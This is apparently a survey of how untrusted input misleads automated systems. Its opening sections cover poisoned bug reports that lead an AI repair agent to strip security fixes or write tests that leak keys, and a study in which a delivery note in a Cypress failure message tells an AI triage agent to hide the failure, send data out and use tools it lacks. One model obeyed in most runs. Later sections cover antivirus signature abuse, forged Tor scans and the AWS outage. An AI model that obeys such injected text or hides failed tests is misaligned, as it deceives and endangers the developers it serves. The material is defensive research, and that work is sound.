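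Tests are especially unlikely to catch a patch that removes a security fix. The project's older code had the weakness and presumably passed its tests, so a patch that restores that code will usually pass too, unless the developers added a test along with the fix. This may explain why seven of the 14 such patches failed outright and the other seven did not. A project can catch more of these patches with little effort by adding a test for every security flaw it fixes.

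The bug report can also mislead the repair agent about the correct result. An agent often begins by reproducing the reported fault, and it treats the fault as repaired when the program behaves as the report says it should. If the report describes a security check as a fault, a test that confirms the check is gone will pass once the agent removes it. The agent produced patches that passed both for false reports that came with tests and for those that did not.

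A patch can even change the tests. Przymus and colleagues note that an adversary may target the test files or the settings that control how tests run, so that passing the tests is weaker evidence that the patch is correct. A project can forbid its repair agent from editing these files, but some genuine repairs require new or corrected tests.

Running the tests can cause harm. Ten of the false reports asked for patches with test code that would leak secret keys or contact an outside server as soon as it ran, and all ten patches passed. If the test system had held real keys and an open network connection, the damage would have been done before the test results came back. The researchers recommend running tests in an isolated environment with limited resources, which contains the damage but does not show whether the patch is safe.

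Copilot and o4-mini together stopped 35 attacks. Also treating a failed test run as a warning would have raised the total to 38.

### Customers' words in failed tests

A failed test is also a signal, and developers tend to trust it because their own system produced it. But many tests check the text an application displays, which may have come from a customer, and their failure messages quote that text so that an engineer can compare it with the expected text.

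In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) built a small ordering page as a test case. The page was supposed to shorten delivery notes to 40 characters. One note was 407 characters long, and the test that checked the shortening failed. Cypress, a tool for testing websites, printed the whole note in its failure message, which went to an AI agent that summarises failures for the developers.

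The note began as a delivery instruction, then addressed the agent. It described the failure as a known, harmless fault and contained requests for the agent to omit the failure from the summary, send details of it to an outside address, use tools the agent had not been given, and add a link that would carry data out.

Mikhalev tried three open models between 8 and 29 November 2026. One acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (95%). The other two did so in only 12 and 9, but they copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A person would probably ignore it there, but a second agent that read the summary might act on it.

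None of the attempts succeeded, even with the model that nearly always complied. The agent could read the test run only through a gateway and could post one message through a separate program, the notifier. It held no passwords or keys for the testing service, the chat system or the computers it ran on. Cline's agent had a similar weakness in how it read text, but it could run any command.

The 165 triages measure how consistently the model responded to one note, so they do not show how it would respond to others. Mikhalev designed both the attack and the restrictions, and the system is a demonstration that is not used in production. An attacker trying to defeat the restrictions might find a gap that this note did not expose.

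Limiting the agent's tools can't stop it from hiding a failed test, just as such limits did not stop Nakajima's forensic agent from hiding evidence. The developers may then release software that the failed test should have stopped. In Mikhalev's design, the notifier writes the facts of the run, so a failed test should still appear in the message even if the model leaves it out.

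## Security software tricked into deleting legitimate files

Mikhalev limited the harm from a misled agent by giving it almost no power to act. Security software can't work that way, because removing malware requires wide access to a computer. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for threats, can delete or isolate a file without human approval. An adversary can misuse it without persuading a language model, because a few bytes that the software mistakes for malware are enough to make it act against a harmless file.

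### How scanners recognise malware

Antivirus and EDR products recognise much malware by signatures, stored descriptions of known malicious files. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman et al., 2016) describes the two main kinds. A hash is a number computed from a whole file or a fixed part of it, and in practice only identical content produces the same number. A byte pattern is one or more short sequences of bytes, sometimes with gaps between them, that the scanner looks for inside a file. One pattern can catch many variants of the same malware, but it can also match a file unrelated to malware.

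Wressnegger and colleagues tested how often five antivirus scanners, four of them commercial, flag harmless programs that contain byte patterns used to detect malware. They inferred 1,147 such patterns from the scanners' reactions to real malware and inserted them into harmless Windows programs, such as the calculator. The scanners flagged 68% of the patterns in these programs. The rate ranged from 23% to 95% across scanners, so some evidently checked much more than the pattern itself.

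When deletion is automatic, a false match can destroy unrelated data, because the scanner deletes the whole file. A web server typically writes every visitor's requests to one log, and a database may keep thousands of customers' records in a few files. Text from one customer can therefore cause the scanner to delete the records of all the others.

The 2016 study described three such attacks, on a log of failed logins, a user's mailbox and a browser's stored cookies. Deleting the login log would hide attempts to guess passwords and could disable tools that read the log to block them.

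### SafeBreach's tests on servers and databases

*EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023) showed that an outsider could use the same weakness to destroy a company's main database. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells software for testing companies' defences. They looked for the shortest text that would make Microsoft Defender, the security software included with Windows, delete a file. They found one of 15 characters, which is short enough to fit in many ordinary form fields.

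An attacker could plant the text through normal use of a website. In one test, someone registered with a username containing the text, the site stored it in its database, and Defender deleted the database. In another, a web server logged a visitor's request containing the text, and Defender deleted the log. Neither attack needed a password or a flaw in the website.

The same text also triggered Kaspersky's EDR product on Linux servers. Bar and Cohen report successful tests on the widely used databases MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, their later slides, lists only four, leaving out SQLite. The tests do not show how many real websites were at risk. A site would have been safe if its form rejected the text, it encrypted the stored data, or its administrators had excluded the database from scanning.

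Logs could spread the damage because organisations often copy them, along with the planted text, to a central system such as Splunk. Defender could also delete the log of its own detections, which an investigator would need to understand what had happened. One slide shows Defender quarantining a file, so some of these "deletions" may have been quarantines, which move a file to an isolated folder.

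### What the machine-learning result shows

The planted text did not work against CrowdStrike, Palo Alto's Cortex XDR or SentinelOne. Bar and Cohen attribute this to the products' use of machine learning instead of byte patterns. A learned model usually weighs many features of a file, so one short piece of text is less likely to determine the result.

This finding shows that a security product can avoid this particular weakness. Products based on machine learning may still mistake a harmless file for malware, either on their own or because an adversary causes the error. Bar and Cohen searched for text that matched byte patterns, not for files that a learned model would misclassify, which would require a different test.

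Simple limits on scanning also reduced the danger without requiring products to give up byte patterns. Avast and AVG scanned only files with certain extensions, and Trend Micro reacted only if the pattern was at the start of a file, where an outsider can rarely put text.

### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's responses

SafeBreach reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2023, and Microsoft released a fix in April under the identifier CVE-2023-24860. In its advisory, Microsoft (2023) rated the flaw "Important" and gave it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account, but Microsoft listed no known attacks.

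The fix protected the databases in SafeBreach's tests but left several kinds of server log exposed. Microsoft classed the remaining problem as a moderate denial of service (an attack that makes a system or its data unavailable) and left open whether it would fix it later. A lower rating is reasonable because losing a log usually does less harm than losing a database. But a log may hold the only evidence of a break-in, so an intruder who can delete it can do more than cause a brief disruption.

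In August 2023, Bar and Cohen reported that the fix did not cover an older MySQL storage format. In December, Microsoft issued a second fix for CVE-2023-36010, which had the same rating and score. This fix exempted MySQL data with a recognised layout, but genuine data does not always have that layout. By early 2024, the researchers could again delete all four databases.

| What Defender could delete | After the April 2023 fix | After the December 2023 fix |
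|---|---|---|
| Windows event logs | Protected | Protected |
| MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases | Protected, except for MySQL's older format | Exposed |
| Logs of web and file-transfer servers | Exposed | Exposed |
| Defender's own detection log | Exposed | Exposed |

Microsoft replied that it had improved Defender's detection and built-in exclusions, and that customers could choose settings under which Defender quarantines files or takes no automatic action. Microsoft considered this a good balance between risk and the protection users expect. The table describes Defender as SafeBreach presented it in April 2024. Microsoft typically updates Defender's scanning engine every month, so these results can't show which attacks would work in late 2026.

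Kaspersky did not regard the problem as a security vulnerability but said it was planning improvements. Techzine's report on the April 2024 talk, *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss*, describes a later patch from Kaspersky, but the talk's slides list no fix. Techzine also calls Cortex XDR susceptible to manipulation without explaining how, although the planted patterns had not affected it in SafeBreach's tests.

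### Aikido and the redirection of real deletions

An earlier SafeBreach project, which Yair presented in *Aikido* in 2022, also made security software delete legitimate files, but the software had detected real threats. A local user placed a malicious file on the computer, then changed where the file's path led before the software removed it. The software deleted a legitimate file instead.

Aikido required someone who could already run programs on the computer, whereas a stranger on the internet could plant the patterns. Aikido did not require administrator rights, because the security software had them, so an ordinary user could delete another person's data or the drivers that Windows needs to start.

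Six of the 11 products Yair tested were vulnerable, including Defender, Avast, AVG and Trend Micro's Apex One, whose vendors released fixes. SentinelOne was also vulnerable, although planted patterns later failed against it. It used machine learning to judge files, but this did not ensure that it deleted the right file afterward.

Johnivan (2026) reported on 20 April, in *Microsoft Defender Flaws Exploited on Windows, Two Left Unpatched*, that attackers were exploiting three other flaws in Defender and that Microsoft had fixed one. BlueHammer, the one it fixed, exploited the timing of Defender's threat removal, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Defender Zero-Day Exploits Cloud Restore To Grant SYSTEM Privileges*. A government notice, *Dangerous “RedSun” zero-day vulnerability discovered in Microsoft Defender*, traces the second flaw, RedSun, to Defender's handling of malicious files.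 Like Aikido, both start with a local user and misuse the clean-up step, but they could give that user full control of the computer.

### Poisoning the signatures themselves

An adversary can also corrupt the rules that scanners use, without touching the victim's files. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three legitimate programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. According to Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

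The day before, someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files altered to contain fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. The slides for *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explain how this led to the false alarms. Microsoft's system mistook the altered files for disguised malware and generated new signatures from them. At least one signature came from a harmless part of a file, so it also matched the original program on customers' computers.

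The altered files reached Microsoft through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' scanners and shares the results. Because antivirus companies used one another's verdicts as evidence, a few false detections could spread through the industry. Two of the altered files appeared in a testing laboratory's malware collection, so a scanner could earn credit for flagging them.

Microsoft changed its system to recognise such files and give them only signatures that match the exact file. It also proposed that companies sharing a sample state where it came from. Exact matching catches fewer new variants, but it prevents a signature for an altered file from matching the original.

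#### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had secretly tried for years to make rivals' products flag harmless files. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also alleged that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied Kaspersky Lab's detections. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, according to *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, iTnews' edited version of the story.

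Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the allegations and said that similar attacks had caused false detections in its own products in 2012. It did acknowledge a public experiment in 2010, in which it uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal to show that vendors copied one another. Kaspersky says it uploaded 20 files, while Reuters reported ten and said that up to 14 companies had flagged them all within a week and a half.

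Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web made small changes to clean files, sent them to a testing laboratory and told it that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files, and a week later about half of all products did. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals.

Microsoft's evidence leaves little doubt that someone poisoned the industry's shared data, but it doesn't show who. Neither the anonymous accounts nor Kaspersky's denial settles that question.

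### Limiting the damage from a false match

Quarantine is safer than deletion because staff can restore a harmless file. It protects almost as well, since quarantined malware can't run either. But a website still stops working if its database is quarantined, so the harm depends on how quickly someone notices and restores it. The quarantine folder also needs protection from the software's own mistakes, because Aikido could delete that folder too.

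A separate backup can replace a deleted file, but a backup made after the attack also contains the planted text, so the scanner may delete the restored file too. Before restoring the file, staff would have to remove the text or correct the scanner's rule.

Bitcoin users ran into this problem in 2014 because every computer that runs the full Bitcoin software stores transaction data received from strangers. *Stoned Bitcoin* (Stevens, 2014) describes two transactions from that April that contained pieces of an old computer virus called Stoned. The pieces could not infect anything, but they could set off antivirus software.

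The same month, a user reported in Bitcoin Core's *SAV reported bitcoind infected w Silly.218, crashed bitcoind (likely false positive)* (2014) that Symantec's antivirus software had found the pattern of another old virus in a Bitcoin database file and deleted the file, which crashed the program and corrupted the database. Users could rebuild the database from the stored transactions, but a company may not be able to rebuild a private customer database this way.

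The developers considered asking users to exclude Bitcoin's data folder from scanning, but one pointed out that malware could then hide there. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *DOS/STONED incident*, Microsoft's narrower fix stopped its software from flagging the transaction record as Stoned but still let it detect the real virus.

Wressnegger and colleagues recommend a similar distinction, using patterns that apply only to certain file types and a list of files that the scanner must not quarantine. A scanner could still check a database and alert staff, but leave any deletion to a person. Automatic quarantine makes more sense for a newly downloaded program, because it could do harm as soon as it runs and the user can usually download it again. File type isn't always enough to decide, since a separate malicious program could load code from a data file.

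Applications can also reduce the risk by changing how they store outsiders' text. Some mail programs keep each message in its own file, so a false match makes the user lose one message instead of the whole mailbox. Bitcoin's developers scrambled the stored data with a random key, so an outsider who doesn't know the key can't predict which bytes will be on the disk. In *blockstorage*, maflcko (2023) proposed this change for the transaction files because antivirus software might quarantine or delete them. The scrambling became the default in version 28, but older versions and other programs could no longer read the files, as a user reported in Bitcoin Core's *v27 node thinks my v28 / master block database is corrupted* (2024).

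## Forged network scans that took Tor relays offline in 2024

In October 2024, someone used forged network traffic to make hosting companies act against customers who volunteer to run servers for Tor. Tor is an anonymity network that passes each user's encrypted traffic through several of these servers, called relays, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the website they are visiting.

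The forged traffic consisted of connection attempts that falsely appeared to come from Tor relays. Monitoring systems recorded them as hostile scans and automatically sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies, some of which took the relays offline.

### The complaints

The complaints began on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's official account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). The first ones accused the directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of available relays, of port scanning, or trying to connect to many computers to find out which services they run. The evidence was weak. The log in one complaint, described in the Tor Project's *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning*, showed about one attempt every several hours.

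By 29 October, ordinary relays were also drawing complaints, and their operators compared notes in a mailing-list thread that Bourdon started, *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*. One operator had 11 addresses at the German hosting company Hetzner, and only the three that ran relays drew complaints. If the forger had picked three of the 11 at random, the chance of picking exactly those three would have been 1 in 165.

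On 7 November, the Tor Project announced that investigators had found the source of the forged packets and shut it down. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), gus credited anonymous contributors and Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning. The Tor Project did not name the culprit, and SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* listed only possible types of attacker, such as governments and criminals.

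### Why the first packet does not prove its sender

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. The network uses only the destination address to deliver a packet, so a false sender address does not stop it from arriving.

Most connections, including remote logins, use a protocol called TCP, which starts each connection with three packets. The client sends the first to request a connection. If the server accepts, it replies with a random 32-bit number, which the client must use in the third packet to complete the connection. The server sends this reply to the address given in the first packet, so someone who forged that address normally never sees the number and would have to guess it from about 4.3 billion possible values.

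A completed connection is therefore strong evidence that the sender can receive traffic at the address. It is weaker evidence about who is responsible, since an intruder may be using the computer, and Tor's exit relays, the last in each chain, connect to websites on behalf of strangers. But the forger mostly targeted non-exit relays, which normally exchange traffic only with Tor users and other relays. A complaint that one of them was scanning the internet should have seemed odd to anyone who knew this.

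Some accounts, including *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) by the non-profit Osservatorio Nessuno, describe the forged traffic as failed login attempts. That is almost certainly wrong, because a login attempt requires a completed connection.

### How operators recognised the forgery

A server usually answers a first packet even if it refuses the connection. When the sender's address is forged, the answer goes to the computer at that address. Network engineers call these answers backscatter.

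Bourdon at first found nothing in the relays' network records to support the complaint. Bourdon then noticed that computers around the world were sending all four relay machines a trickle of replies to connections the machines had never opened. The replies came from port 22, the usual entry point for remote logins and the one named in the complaints. Other operators soon found the same pattern.

Some Tor relays use port 22 for ordinary Tor traffic, so a simple count of backscatter can wrongly include their answers as replies to forged packets. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, counted ten such relays at the time.

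One operator tested this more directly by blocking all traffic from a relay to the network that had complained. The block began on 30 October, yet there was a new complaint that the relay had contacted that network on 3 November. Palmer (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, pointed out that such a rule can't stop forged packets, because they never pass through the relay. Another operator replied that the rule could still help convince a hosting company that the relay had not sent the packets. The rule isn't conclusive evidence, since an intruder in control of the relay could remove it. The hosting company's record of outgoing traffic would be stronger.

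One participant in the discussion reinstalled a relay from scratch before learning of the forgery, because they could not rule out a break-in. The forged packets caused this unnecessary repair even though no automated repair system was involved.

### How a packet became a suspension

Each false complaint involved at least three organisations. The forger's network provider let out packets with false source addresses. A monitoring system elsewhere logged them, and software emailed a complaint based on the log to the relay's hosting company, which forwarded it to the operator or acted on it. None of these organisations established that the relay had sent the packets before the complaint was passed on or acted on.

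The accusation looked more serious at each step. Hosting companies received complaints that described unverified packets as a series of attacks. One complaint listed three packets, and another listed nine attempts over two days.

Many of the complaints came from the firm WatchDogCyberDefense. *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"* (Bourdon, 2024) says the firm sent them automatically without trying to exclude forged senders. The firm told Bourdon that it also looked up addresses on VirusTotal, the service through which altered files had reached Microsoft in 2013. A bad reputation there would add little evidence if it came from other people's reports of the same forged packets. After the incident, the firm began working on a way to identify forged addresses, according to SecurityWeek.

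Hosting companies had some excuse for not investigating. Corallo (2024), in a reply to Bourdon's plea, wrote that many networks send automatic complaints on crude criteria, and that large hosting companies receive too many to look into. But the hosting companies were also well placed to check, since a relay's real traffic has to pass through their networks. Their responses varied widely:

| Hosting company | What relay operators reported |
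|---|---|
| Hetzner | Forwarded complaints, usually without further action |
| OVH | Sent one operator four complaints but left the service running |
| Vultr | Closed one operator's four complaints without further action |
| IONOS | Locked an account with about ten servers |
| DataClub | Shut down a relay without notice |
| A data centre in the United States | Disconnected a server's power, leaving a relay offline for about 72 hours |

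Staff at Hetzner and another company, Linode, understood the problem when Bourdon dealt with them. Some operators didn't expect their companies to be as understanding. One participant suggested falsely telling less sympathetic companies that the relay might have malware, because they hear that explanation all the time.

#### Complaints after 7 November

Complaints continued after the source was stopped. Dingledine warned operators to expect several more days of them while hosting companies worked through old reports, and advised them to check the timestamps before assuming a new attack had begun. Soon afterwards, Hetzner forwarded a complaint about attempts on 5 and 6 November.

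Delay does not explain every later report. One network operator recorded forged packets until 9 November, then received a complaint dated 12 November about an attempt on the 11th. Dingledine thought the forger might have moved to a new host or someone else might have copied the attack, but hoped the operator had misread harmless traffic. In comments under gus's announcement, another operator reported stray answers at a relay started only after the shutdown, but none at machines that had never run relays. That operator later suspected a different cause, so it is unclear how long the original attack continued.

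### The effect on Tor

The Tor Project described the impact as limited. It said a few relays went offline temporarily and users noticed nothing, but many operators suffered stress and inconvenience. On 8 November, gus was still asking for help getting operators' accounts reinstated and persuading providers to unblock the directory authorities.

More than "a few" relays may have been lost. The operator whose account IONOS locked lost about ten servers, only two of which were back by 8 November, and another participant mentioned roughly ten more at IONOS that went offline at the same time. The forged packets may not explain all of these losses. The first operator acknowledged that having about 13 of the company's cheapest servers might have looked like abuse. No one appears to have published a full count, and many operators were not on the mailing list. Losing 20 or 30 relays would not seriously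 weaken a network with thousands.

### Older ways to block legitimate users

#### Log-reading tools in 2007

An earlier attack put a false address in the text of a log, rather than in a packet as the forger did in 2024. *Log injection*, published on dcid.me by the security developer Daniel Cid in June 2007, describes the problem in DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts, three tools that monitored the logs of login services and blocked any address that produced too many failures.

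The tools searched for certain phrases without checking whether they appeared in an untrusted field, so a visitor could send text that resembled a different log message and named someone else's address. By default, DenyHosts blocked that address after five such entries. Cid could also make DenyHosts block everyone, overriding the server's list of permitted addresses.

The developers of Fail2ban and BlockHosts released fixes before Cid published. DenyHosts had no official fix at the time, but Launchpad's *CVE-2007-4323* records a later one in Ubuntu. Requiring a completed connection would not have helped, because the visitor had made one. The log contained the true address, but the tools read the wrong part of the line. Manivannan and Alharthi address the same mistake by separating client fields from provider fields.

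Ormandy (2007), in *Re: Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, had reported similar flaws the year before. Ormandy considered the tools fundamentally flawed and recommended preventing weak passwords and ignoring failed logins. Cid (2007), replying under the same title, agreed that automated blocking was dangerous and added that an attacker could also make network security systems block false addresses if they reacted to traffic that did not require a completed connection. The forger in 2024 exploited the same weakness, but the block came through an email to a hosting company.

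#### Account lockouts in 2017

Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, which stops an intruder from guessing indefinitely. Failed attempts count no matter who makes them, so an intruder who knows only people's usernames can lock those people out of their accounts.

IBM X-Force's *QakBot Banking Trojan Causes Massive Active Directory Lockouts* (2017) describes account lockouts at several organisations. QakBot is malware that steals from companies' bank accounts. To spread within a network, it tried common passwords on many accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and their access. The failed logins locked hundreds to thousands of users out of their computers and company servers in quick succession.

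The failed logins were real, and nobody had forged an address. Threatpost describes the lockouts as a side effect, and they probably hurt the thieves too by drawing attention to the malware. IBM recommended an emergency account that security staff could use to restore service and find the source during a lockout, with an alert for any attempt to use it.

### Safeguards

The forger needed a network provider that let its customers send packets with other people's addresses. Engineers have recommended since 1998 that providers drop such packets as they leave a customer's network. They have to be filtered near the source, because a network that carries traffic for much of the internet can't easily tell which senders' addresses to expect. But a provider that filters mainly protects other people's networks, and an attack like the one on Tor needs only one provider that doesn't filter.

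Organisations that receive traffic can protect themselves and others by acting only on completed connections. A monitoring system could accept suspicious connections on a decoy server and complain only if the sender completes the connection. It would not report scanners that send only first packets, but it could still count them in its own statistics. WatchDogCyberDefense's firewall refused the connections in the logs that operators published, so those entries could not contain the evidence needed to accuse anyone.

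Automatic blocking should also exempt some addresses, such as those of an organisation's administrators and essential services. During the attack, the Tor Project advised hosting companies to ignore complaints about port 22 scans from known Tor addresses, according to CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions*. That made sense as an emergency measure, but a permanent exemption would also protect a relay that someone had actually broken into. A better rule would send such complaints to a person, who could compare them with the hosting company's traffic records. The exemption must also take priority over every block. Otherwise, a command to block everyone could override it, as in DenyHosts.

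Blocks that expire limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Suppose a company locks an account after ten wrong passwords. If only an administrator can unlock it, malware can keep an employee out all night with ten guesses. If the lock ends after 15 minutes, the malware has to make about 40 guesses an hour, and the employee regains access soon after staff remove the malware. However, expiry also gives a password guesser up to 960 attempts a day on each account instead of ten. Expiry does less against forged packets when a single packet can trigger a block, since 24 packets a day could keep renewing a one-hour block. But access would return after the forgery stopped, whereas the operators at IONOS had to ask for their access to be restored.

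Checking the sender does not prevent every induced block. *Advisory* (2026), a notice to Tor relay operators, describes how an outsider could trigger Hetzner's own system for detecting scans by its customers. Many servers contact other computers in response to outsiders' requests, for example to check incoming email or show a link preview. By choosing where the server connects, an outsider could make its traffic resemble a scan. The server really sends these packets, so Hetzner's traffic records would confirm the accusation. Internet routing failures had already triggered the same detection without an attacker.

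Hetzner replied that customers were responsible for dealing with this and that it blocked addresses only after "manual verification". However, a block lasts until the customer responds. In *Alleged Netscan Hetzner*, a relay operator described receiving a warning on the 24th of the month with a deadline of the 27th, although Hetzner's staff were on leave until the 29th. The automatic link for checking whether the problem had been resolved did not work. A block that expired would at least have limited the outage, and Hetzner could impose it again if the server resumed scanning.

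## Amazon's October 2025 outage and misleading health checks without an attacker

On 20 October 2025, an automated safeguard in Amazon's cloud took working servers out of service because they had failed their health checks. The checks failed because the cloud was still recovering from a fault the night before, not because anyone had forged the results. The safeguard made the disruption worse.

The outage began in US-EAST-1, AWS's group of data centres in northern Virginia. Capacity, a trade news site, lists Reddit, Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and Venmo among the services it disrupted. The best account of the causes is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one of the summaries the company publishes after its largest failures. Outsiders can't check most of the internal details, but the account is more credible because it is specific and mostly unflattering to AWS.

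### How an address record became empty

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's entry automatically because the machines behind it change often. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan specifying which load balancers (systems that divide incoming connections among servers) should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans.

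Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan, which the slow one overwrote with its older one. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of outdated plans, which deleted the plan now in use and left DynamoDB's main address with no IP addresses.

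The slow Enactor had relied on a signal that was accurate but out of date. Repeating the check just before the overwrite would probably have prevented the failure. The automation could not repair the empty record because deleting the active plan had left it unable to apply new plans. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

### Why working servers failed their health checks

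The outage continued after AWS restored DynamoDB. The system that manages the physical machines beneath AWS's virtual servers needs DynamoDB to check on each machine every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the system lost track of many machines. Once DynamoDB was back, it had to re-register so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited new work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had re-registered every machine.

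That exposed another backlog. New virtual servers could start, but their network configuration arrived late, so for a while they could not communicate properly.

AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate system that regularly tests its nodes, the machines that receive customers' connections, and removes any that appear unhealthy. That morning, the health-checking system put new virtual servers into service before their network configuration was complete. Some checks failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. When the next check succeeded, the system restored what it had removed, and the cycle repeated.

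This switching gave the health-checking system more work, which delayed further checks. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. Failover is meant to move traffic away from a broken zone, but here it took working capacity out of service. Customers' applications returned more connection errors if the remaining capacity could not carry the load.

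| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m., 20 October | Engineers have restored the record |
| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin at some load balancers |
| 6:52 a.m. | AWS's monitoring detects the health-check problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network configuration times return to normal |
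| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch failover back on |

Switching off automatic failover let all the healthy nodes return and resolved the connection errors, but AWS dates the end of the load-balancer problem to 2:09 p.m., when failover resumed. If a zone had really failed during the four and a half hours in between, engineers would presumably have had to redirect the traffic themselves. They accepted that risk because failover was doing more harm than good.

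#### Services that lost capacity

The failed checks also affected AWS services that use the load balancer. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, was among the worst hit. From 7:04 a.m., failed checks caused the termination of servers that Lambda used internally, and it could not replace them as it normally would because launches of new servers were still impaired. Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 a.m., and AWS held back less urgent work in the meantime.

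Callers to companies that used Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. AWS restored Connect at 1:20 p.m. AWS's service for issuing temporary login credentials had errors and delays from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m.

The automation in Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, failed for a different reason. It replaces servers whose credentials have expired, but the replacements could not start. This left some customers' systems stuck partway through a repair and unable to answer queries. Operators finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the event officially ended.

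During the first part of the outage, AWS's support site blocked legitimate users from their support cases because its account-information system returned invalid information. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses.

### How removing capacity can cause more failures

When automation removes a server, the others take over its work. If they have too little spare capacity, they slow down and may fail their own health checks. The automation then removes them too, which raises the load on the rest.

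In a hypothetical example, ten servers share 800 requests a second, and each can handle 100. Faulty health checks cause the system to remove three working servers.

| Servers in service | Requests per second for each | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | Normal |
| 9 | 89 | Normal |
| 8 | 100 | At the limit |
| 7 | 114 | Overloaded |
| 6 | 133 | Further overloaded |

The first three failed checks were false, but the fourth may be true, because a server that receives 114 requests a second may respond too slowly. An engineer who investigates at that point will find overloaded servers and may conclude that the earlier health checks were also right.

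If N servers can each handle c requests a second and the total load is L requests a second, automation can safely remove at most N − L/c of them. For 10 servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, under a total load of 800, the limit is 10 − 800/100 = 2. If an application is spread evenly over three zones, removing one raises the load on the other two by half, which overloads them if they were already running above two-thirds of capacity.

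AWS confirms only part of this pattern. It reports that some applications had too little capacity left, but not that their overloaded servers then failed further checks. The feedback it describes was in the health-checking system itself, where unstable results created more work and the resulting delays triggered failover.

### Amazon's limit on automatic failover

AWS promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. In the ten-server example, a cap of two removed servers would keep the load on each remaining server at or below 100 requests a second, however many checks failed.

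If four of the ten servers had really broken, the cap would have left two of them in service, and a quarter of all requests would have failed. But without the cap, the six working servers would each have received 133 requests a second and might have failed as well. A cap therefore makes sense even if the automation can't tell whether the failures are real.

AWS calls the limit a "velocity control mechanism" and gives no figures. If it limits only how fast capacity is removed, it would delay the damage but not prevent it when checks keep failing for hours, as they did that morning. It also applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them could still remove a lot of capacity together. AWS does not mention a similar limit on terminating servers, which is harder to reverse than removal.

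People, like automation, can remove too much capacity. In February 2017, an AWS employee trying to take a few storage servers out of use mistyped a command and removed a larger set, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. A cap on all removals, whether ordered by a person or a program, could guard against both kinds of mistake.

AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict between them and add protection against incorrect plans. It promised to test the recovery process that had stalled and to limit new work based on the length of the queue.

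### What an accident can show about forged signals

The failover software acted on the results of the health checks regardless of their cause, so it would have removed the same capacity if an attacker had produced the same results. The accident is therefore good evidence of how much damage a misleading signal can do in a large production system, where researchers can't easily run such tests.

The failures in the October 2025 outage arose inside AWS's own network, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that a customer or stranger could reach the health-checking system. The outage is therefore not evidence that an outsider could have caused the failures.

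An adversary would also choose the time and the signal. In the ten-server example, at a busier hour with 900 requests a second, removing only two servers would overload the rest. An adversary could make the failures look less erratic, or switch to another signal once engineers had disabled failover. But this accident happened when AWS was struggling to start replacement servers, a condition an outsider would find hard to create. A deliberate attack could therefore do more or less damage than the accident did.

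### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

A similar cascade stopped Microsoft's Exchange Online email service worldwide on 12 November 2026, but in that case the servers really had failed. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made network gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, making them more likely to fail too. More than 80% eventually stopped responding. Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no evidence of an attack.

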